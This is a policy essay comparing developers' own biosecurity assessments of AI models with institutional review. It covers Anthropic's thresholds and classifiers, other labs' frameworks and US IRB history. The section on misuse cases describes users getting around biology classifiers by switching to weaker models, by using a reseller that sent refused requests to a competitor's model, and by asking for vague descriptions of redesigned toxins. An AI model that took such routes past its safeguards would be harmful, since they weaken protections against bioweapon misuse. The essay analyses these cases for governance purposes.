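# Who Should Assess the Biosecurity Risk of AI Models: Developers or Formal Review Bodies?

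## What is being assessed, and why does it matter who does it?

The biosecurity risk assessment of an AI model is a judgement about how far the model could help someone cause serious harm with a biological agent, for instance by starting an epidemic. In most cases the company or laboratory that built the model makes this judgement and then decides whether to release it. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued that voluntary assessment of new biological models would not suffice. They noted that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect human subjects or to ensure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely.

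Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to a biological agent or its accidental release, for example through rules for handling Ebola virus. Biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse of agents, knowledge or tools. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were a failure of biosecurity. Most of the debate about AI concerns deliberate misuse, although a pathogen designed with a model's help could also escape by accident.

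### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model, such as Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, works in language and code across many subjects. Such a model can learn biology without being built for it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the training text includes scientific papers and online discussions of biology, so the model learns virology and genetics along with other subjects.

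The worry here is about people with little training. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models lower the barriers to misuse. Search engine users must find and reconcile the right pages themselves, whereas a model can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. Sandbrink's historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology. A good assistant might have caught some of that scientist's mistakes, though the cult also failed for other reasons.

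Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that biology novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate on hard computer-based problems than those with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, found that access to models did not significantly improve participants' ability to complete the tasks. Both studies used models from 2025, which were much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

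A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life, and that it can generate sequences as long as a small genome. Beginners can do little with such models. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could make little of the results. The worry is that experts could use such tools to create pathogens worse than any found in nature, raising what Sandbrink calls the ceiling of harm.

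Work with these models is often dual-use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can serve good or harmful ends. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy into a patient's cells. Someone could use the same model to design a virus that causes worse disease and evades immunity from vaccines.

Much of the work is also in silico, meaning it is done entirely on computers. For example, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. That step was in silico, but the researchers then built the designs and tested them in a laboratory, where 16 proved viable. Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

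The two kinds of model also call for different safeguards. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request. A genome model processes sequences and has no representation of what the user wants them for. As Chan and colleagues point out, most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, such as limits on who may use it and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The developers differ too. A few large companies make the leading general-purpose models, but one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developer who assesses the risk may therefore be a company with staff for the purpose or a few academics who, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, may have no expertise in biosecurity.

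This division is blurring. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects biologists to put their questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the output in plain language. Claude has already independently designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. Assessors of general-purpose models now have to consider what these models offer experts as well as novices.

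### Testing, assessing and deciding

The word "evaluation" often covers three separate jobs. A capability test measures what a model can do. A risk assessment also takes into account who would use that capability, what obstacles they would still face and how much harm could follow. A release decision determines who gets the model, in what form and with what safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains all three. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. These are test results, and nobody could infer the probability of an attack from them.

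The assessment depended on whether the model reached a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model reached the threshold. It treated the model as if it had, and judged that, with the protections around the model, the remaining risk was "low, but still not negligible".

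Anthropic then decided to release the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block certain biology tasks, and to give vetted organisations and individuals a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.1. Both versions have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so their underlying capability is the same. Their risks differ because different people can access that capability. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but still applied the wider restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for the previous Mythos model. The thresholds alone therefore did not determine the decision.

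Changing any part of the assessment, such as the assumed user, can change the answer even if the test score stays the same. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack enough practical skill. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more because it has specialists and equipment. An insider at a laboratory can bypass checks that would stop an outsider.

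The risk also depends on motive, and the record is somewhat reassuring. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But that record comes from a time when few people had both the skill and the wish to do harm, and the concern is that general-purpose models could give more people the skill.

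Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that assessors prioritize pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, because the damage from an agent that does not spread from person to person is self-limiting.

The decision to release a model involves questions that a risk assessment leaves out. One is how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recorded about 40% fewer blocked biology requests in early testing and said that the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another is whether the developer can restrict the model after release. A company that runs a model as a service can later tighten the safeguards or withdraw access,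 but a developer that publishes the weights cannot. The developers of the first Evo model left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data and then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. The virus family they used was benign, but Evo's developers could not have stopped them from using a more dangerous one.

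Different people can do each of these jobs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic judged the risk and made the decision. So even when outsiders have "evaluated" a model, the developer may have been the only one with a say in what happened next.

### Why the assessor matters

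It matters who assesses a model because test scores leave a good deal of room for judgement. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, but complained that the company had not made clear how high a score would have changed that verdict. When the evidence permits two answers, the choice between them can depend on the assessor's interests and expertise. A developer gains from releasing a model, in revenue or in academic credit, while the harm from a mistake would fall mostly on other people.

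The question has also become more urgent. In 2023 Sandbrink could still describe the risks as largely speculative. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help towards known weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* lists biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the radio station WDBO reported that this activity included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. Such attempts are weak evidence of what a model could have contributed, but they show that some users do have bad intentions.

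There are two basic ways to arrange the judgement. Under developer self-governance, the developer chooses the tests, judges the results and decides on release without needing anyone else's approval. Under institutional review, a body with a defined membership and defined criteria examines planned work and can stop or change it. The most familiar examples are the committees that must approve research on human subjects in the United States. The two arrangements differ in five ways.

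| Property | Developer self-governance | Institutional review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the assessment? | The developer, sometimes with testers it has invited | A body with a defined membership |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for work within the scope of the rules |
| Are the criteria fixed in advance? | Only if the developer fixes them, and it can revise them | Yes |
| Can the assessor stop the work? | Only in the sense that a developer can stop itself | Yes, or require changes |
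| Does anyone audit the result? | Only if the developer allows it | Varies from system to system |

Both columns describe pure types, and real arrangements mix them. Anthropic defined CB-1 and CB-2 before it tested Mythos 5.1, so it had criteria in advance, but it wrote and applied them itself. Developers of biological models have often had less than that. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build such models, signed Responsible AI x Biodesign, a statement promising to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed in support, point out that the statement did not define the dangerous capabilities and that the signatories had not yet discussed standards for a rigorous evaluation. A signatory could therefore keep the promise with a trivial test. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no third party had published a biosecurity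 assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

Institutional review can be done by insiders. The biosafety committee that examines a risky experiment usually belongs to the same university as the scientist who proposed it, and its members may be that scientist's colleagues. But the scientist cannot begin without the committee's approval, whereas a developer that governs itself can proceed on the basis of its own assessment.

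## How do developers assess their own models?

The largest AI companies write their own rules for judging dangerous capabilities and apply those rules to their own models. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. Anthropic's own process is easy to follow from start to finish because the company publishes its policy, a system card for each new model and, since February 2026, periodic reports on the combined risk from all its models.

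### Anthropic's process

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

Developers start with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to get hold of a known weapon. In the second, a better-resourced team, perhaps including experts, uses one to develop a new weapon. Anthropic calls the second threat model "inherently uncertain".

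Each threat model has a capability threshold. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background.

The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is higher. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic defines this standard in footnotes. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model's help, it could do all the work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so a new model can reach the threshold even if last year's was nearly as good.

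The result of a developer's assessment depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but also wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible because a model can help a strong team a good deal without replacing a rare specialist. Someone who considered any significant help to such a team unacceptable would have set the threshold lower.

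Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, including "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It based its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the highest score any version achieved. This makes the company less likely to underestimate the model's capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests of the later Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also used outside testers and considered their findings in its launch decision.

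Anthropic's specialist teams, including one for biology, summarised the results for Opus 4.6 in a report, and a separate internal team criticised it. Anthropic also consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision.

The July 2026 policy has a similar procedure for risk reports. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Internal critics can embarrass them but cannot overrule them. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends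 heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model that reaches CB-1. The most important are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It vets users who need exemptions from the classifiers and takes precautions against theft of the model's weights. For a model that reaches CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

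Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding than these plans. Once a model reaches CB-2, its developer should be able to make a strong case that the model will not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet this standard itself. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be right, but Anthropic's policy still allows it to release a model that falls short of the standard it recommends for the industry.

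The safeguards also affect users who mean no harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would send the user to an older model, Opus 4.8. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explained that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It gave the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop dangerous work on toxins could also block research into similar drugs.

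After release, Anthropic reassesses its models together in a risk report every three to six months. In this report, unlike in a system card, the company has to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards and judge whether the benefits justify it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that the benefits justified the risk because continuing its work kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things. An outside assessor might well have agreed, but would have had less reason to count the company's own position as a benefit.

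The next report came out on 14 August. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in the use of the classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The public sees a redacted version of each report. Anthropic can remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because someone could use it to cause harm. It discloses that each redaction exists and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. An external review is compulsory only if the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not make a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one at any time, and Anthropic says it is working towards making external reviews regular practice.

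### Which models have reached the thresholds?

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because the model's scores had improved to the point where Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The company had not established that the model could do this. In one of its trials, people with access to Claude 4 models had produced much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet, although planning is much easier than laboratory work.

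This was a cautious way to handle the uncertainty. A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may get it only after someone has misused the model. But if the developer acts earlier, some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, and legitimate biologists will have put up with them in the meantime.

Anthropic has since treated Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. But it judged, without being certain, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

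Anthropic judges that no Claude model up to and including Mythos 5.2 has reached CB-2. In February 2026, when it placed Opus 4.6 below the corresponding threshold in its old policy, the company already warned that ruling such thresholds out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In May it revised the definition of the novel-weapons threshold and recorded the change in the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026).

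### Other large developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have systems similar to Anthropic's. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Later versions may differ.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
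| Lower threshold | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining and using known weapons | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people | None specific to these weapons |
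| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What follows? | Classifiers, vetted access and security for the weights, with wider coverage at the higher threshold | Safeguards before release, and during development too at the higher threshold | A written case that the safeguards are adequate, before general release |
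| What does it publish? | Policy, system cards and redacted risk reports | Framework and system cards | Framework and model cards |

The three companies describe much the same worry in their lower thresholds but word it differently, so a model could reach one company's threshold and not another's. At all three, people inside the company make the final decision. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached the lower threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

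Other companies have built their frameworks differently. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, the maker of Grok, aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests they were supposed to refuse. This measures how well the safeguards work, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model could do without them. In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic scenarios and considered whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, had not published comparable frameworks by the end of 2025.

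A company that publishes a model's weights would get little use from classifiers and account bans, so its assessment before release has to be right the first time.

### Academic and small developers

Most developers of biological AI models have no equivalent of a Responsible Scaling Officer. Their closest thing to a common policy is Responsible AI x Biodesign, a statement that protein-design researchers launched in March 2024. Its signatories promised to evaluate risky systems before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

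The promise about DNA is the more useful of the two. It is clear what signatories have to do, and an outsider with access to a laboratory's purchase records could check whether they had done it. The promise also applies when a digital design becomes a physical object, so it can help even if nobody noticed that the model was dangerous. But it binds only signatories, and someone planning an attack would have no reason to sign. No body enforces the statement, either.

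The developers of the Evo genome models tried to reduce the risk by excluding from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, reasoning that a model would be bad at designing kinds of viruses it had not been trained on. When Evo 2's developers tested it on the excluded viruses, it performed poorly.

Excluding data from training needs no monitoring after release, which suits an academic group that publishes its weights. It also makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Its main weakness is that others can train the model on the missing data, as happened within weeks of the first Evo model's release. This takes data, computing power and some skill, so the exclusion probably stops casual users and delays capable ones.

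Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, examined about 375 biological models in 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Many biological models do nothing that would help an attacker, so safeguards on them would be pointless. Chan and colleagues cite a more worrying finding, that most of the potentially dangerous tools are fully open source.

### The case for self-assessment

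Developers have some advantages as assessors. They can test a model before anyone else has it, at several stages of training and with the safeguards removed. They also know how they trained it, which they may regard as a trade secret. An outside assessor depends on the developer for this access and information, and may get only a few weeks with a finished model.

When a developer tests its own model, the people who find a problem work for the same company as the people who can fix it. If a tester discovers that a classifier misses a certain kind of request, an engineer can retrain it without waiting for a committee. This speed matters because models change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A six-month review of Mythos 5 that began at its release would have ended after Mythos 5.2 came out.

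A developer that runs its models as a service can also see what people do with them. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that AI providers have "visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, supports this with five cases from biology. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

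The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. If Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

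In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and that its stronger models would have given much more help. According to the February risk report, Sonnet 4 was the most capable model the company had left under its lighter ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's decision about which models needed the stronger protections therefore directly affected what help the researcher could get.

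The third case involved a more capable model, Opus 5. A customer of a service that resold access to Claude used it to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic pointed out that knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

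In one of the last two cases, a researcher built a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers mostly did not intervene, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

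No test before release could have uncovered any of this. A test can show that a model can help with a dangerous experiment, but not that a network of resellers is supplying the model to virologists in countries where it is unavailable. Anthropic also learned from the cases how its own safeguards performed, including which requests got through and where users went when the classifiers stopped them.

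These cases are weaker as evidence of how many people want to cause harm. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim they had bad intentions. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the names of the institutions, the countries and the exact agents, but without them outsiders cannot check whether it interpreted the cases correctly.

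A developer also cannot see everything. The platform in the first case sent requests through a service that keeps no record of their content. The platform's operator was back within days of the ban, and the chikungunya research continued. Anthropic could make its own model harder to use, but it could not control the competitor's model that answered the requests Claude refused. It also had to infer people's intentions from their messages. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that companies do not.

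Most academic developers do not have this advantage. A group that publishes a genome model for anyone to download has no accounts to investigate or requests to read, so it will usually learn of misuse only if someone else discovers it.

These are good reasons to give developers a large part in assessing their models, but weaker reasons to give them the final say. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

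## How does review of human-subjects research work, and how well?

Medical researchers in the United States once judged largely for themselves whether their experiments were ethical. The best-known failure of that arrangement is the US Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts the history. The study began in 1932 and enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

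Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. Any organisation that applied to the federal health department for money to do biomedical or behavioural research on people had to set up an institutional review board (IRB) to review the research and its risks. The Act also created a commission to identify the underlying ethical principles. In its Belmont Report of 1979, the commission settled on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Under these principles, researchers must let people make an informed choice about taking part, keep the risks as low as they can, and not pick subjects just because they are easy to recruit.

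According to GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (1996), the U.S. government built its protections for research subjects piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely in response to disclosures of dangerous or controversial research.

### What the rules require

Most federal agencies that fund research on people follow the Common Rule. The health department's version is *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), published in the Code of Federal Regulations as 45 CFR 46. It applies to research that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

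Two definitions determine whether a project needs review. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, excluding journalism, public health surveillance and national security operations. A human subject is a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples the researcher uses. A project with no human subjects does not need an IRB's approval, even if its results could be dangerous.

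Projects covered by the rules follow one of three routes, depending mainly on the risk to participants. "Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination.

| Route | Typical research | Who decides? | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous surveys, ordinary teaching methods, food tasting | Someone at the institution who knows the rules, with a limited IRB review in some cases | Usually none |
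| Expedited | Listed types of study with minimal risk | One experienced board member | Usually none under the Common Rule |
| Full board | Studies with more than minimal risk, including most trials of new drugs | A majority of the members at a meeting | At least once a year |

Federal guidance advises institutions to have someone other than the investigator decide whether a study is harmless enough to be exempt from review.

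An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no connection to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project cannot take part in reviewing it, except to give information the board asks for. A full board can approve a study only when most of its members are present, including a non-scientist. The outside member does not have to attend, so a university's employees can sometimes approve a colleague's study with no outsider present.

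To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The board also checks how the researchers will select participants, obtain their consent and protect their privacy. The regulations set no numerical limit on risk, so two competent boards can reach different decisions about the same study.

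An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. The researcher cannot override the rejection, because federally supported research that needs review may not begin until the institution has certified that an IRB approved it. Once a study is approved, the researcher needs the board's agreement to change it, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board can send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend or end its approval. It must have procedures for promptly reporting a suspension to the institution and the government.

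### How the rules reach private companies

The Common Rule mostly applies to federally funded research, so it does not cover many trials that drug companies pay for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of the products it regulates, regardless of who pays. A company that wants to sell a new drug needs evidence from human trials, and it cannot start those trials without an IRB's approval. Since 1981 the requirement has extended to research outside institutions, such as trials in doctors' private offices.

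The FDA originally adopted the health department's provisions on membership, approval criteria and suspension. GAO now describes the two sets of rules as similar but not identical. For example, the FDA still requires a yearly review of studies that went through the expedited route.

These rules matter a great deal to industry because 68% of the clinical research on experimental drugs from 2012 to 2021 involved products intended for sale, according to FDA data. But some privately funded research falls outside both sets of rules, such as a study of a new surgical technique that uses no FDA-regulated product.

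### The harms that boards leave out

One clause in the Common Rule's approval criteria sharply limits what IRBs can contribute to biosecurity. Under Section 111 (eCFR), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The clause gives effects on public policy as an example, but its wording is much broader.

Suppose researchers want to give volunteers a mild virus to learn how the immune system responds. The board has to consider whether the volunteers could become seriously ill, but it should not consider whether someone might later use the results to make another virus more dangerous. It can still count the importance of the knowledge, including any good it might do, in the study's favour.

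This exclusion is defensible. A few scientists and laypeople at one university have little basis for predicting how strangers will use a finding years later, and they could use such predictions to block research whose conclusions they disliked. But it also means that an IRB could approve a study whose results later helped a terrorist and still have followed the regulations.

This form of review was therefore never designed to address misuse by third parties. Other bodies deal with other hazards. The National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) names biosafety and animal-care committees alongside IRBs as the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. The record of IRBs is useful evidence about how compulsory committee review works in practice, but it is not evidence that such a committee would stop a deliberate attack.

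### One fake study and three boards

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO investigators had tested the system in 2008 and 2009 by inventing a medical device company. They wrote a vague plan to test a device that would help women heal after surgery, and forged a medical licence for the researcher in charge. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, chosen partly because they required little initial paperwork.

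One board approved the study unanimously after asking for minor changes, such as simpler language in the consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. A member of one of those two boards later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The board that approved the plan had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, although it could have checked this in a public database. It also never saw the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, which one of the other boards had requested. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which said it was reforming its reviews and later closed.

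The investigators also created a fake IRB, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for research involving invasive surgery. The federal health department accepted the fake board's registration and then approved an application from the fake device company that named the board as its reviewer. At the time, three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the information in them was true.

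Three boards, chosen in part for their light paperwork, are too few to estimate how often IRBs make mistakes. But the test shows how much the outcome can depend on the choice of board, since the company needed only one approval. It also shows how heavily reviewers rely on what an applicant gives them. The two careful boards stopped the study because they noticed that important evidence was missing, not because they detected the fraud.

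Boards have also failed in real trials. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects he suffered, but the IRB had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly left the trial to someone not licensed to practise medicine in the United States.

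Sometimes the dispute is about what a board should have required. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 hospitals and other sites compared the effects of higher and lower oxygen levels, both within accepted medical guidelines, on premature babies. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group, while more in the higher-oxygen group developed an eye disorder that can cause blindness. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the health department's oversight office, found that the consent forms approved by the lead site's IRB had not described these risks adequately. It then suspended its enforcement while it developed guidance on how boards should define a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and it was still finalising that guidance in January 2023.

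### Who checks the boards?

The FDA and OHRP inspect few IRBs each year. In 2021 the United States had about 2,300 active boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. GAO found that between 2010 and 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP about seven, which covered less than 1% of the boards OHRP was responsible for. OHRP had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance.

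Only 4% of FDA inspections led to the agency's most serious classification. In 52% of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the IRB had broken the rules. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OHRP's includes less serious violations. OHRP's inspections are also more thorough. It sends a team of eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board at work, while the FDA samples up to three studies. OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections in those 12 years, so its figure is a rough guide at best.

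Many of the violations concerned records. The most common problems in the FDA's formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The quality of a board's minutes may not reflect the quality of its decisions. OHRP found some more worrying cases, in which boards had approved studies without enough information about the risks. Serious consequences were rare. The FDA ordered eight boards to take steps such as halting new approvals, and OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board.

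GAO reported that, by December 2025, the FDA planned to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the FDA could manage. OHRP was developing a better way to choose which boards to inspect, but staff cuts had slowed this work.

### Boards that earn fees from reviews

Independent boards do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Many are businesses that charge for reviews. They make up only about 2% of American IRBs, but their share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share that year.

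Speed is a large part of independent boards' appeal. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks to reach a final decision, while two boards at research institutions took about 18. The faster reviews are not necessarily careless, because independent boards often meet every week and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may spend time improving a study's design as well as checking its safety.

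Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy the client paying them. Senator Warren's office (2023) said that the private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse. GAO reported experts' concerns about possible harm but did not show that private equity owners had made research more dangerous. About 7% of FDA inspections of independent boards led to the most serious classification, compared with 4% overall. This difference may mean that independent boards have more serious problems, but the FDA did not choose boards at random. The three boards asked to approve the fake device were all independent, and only one approved it.

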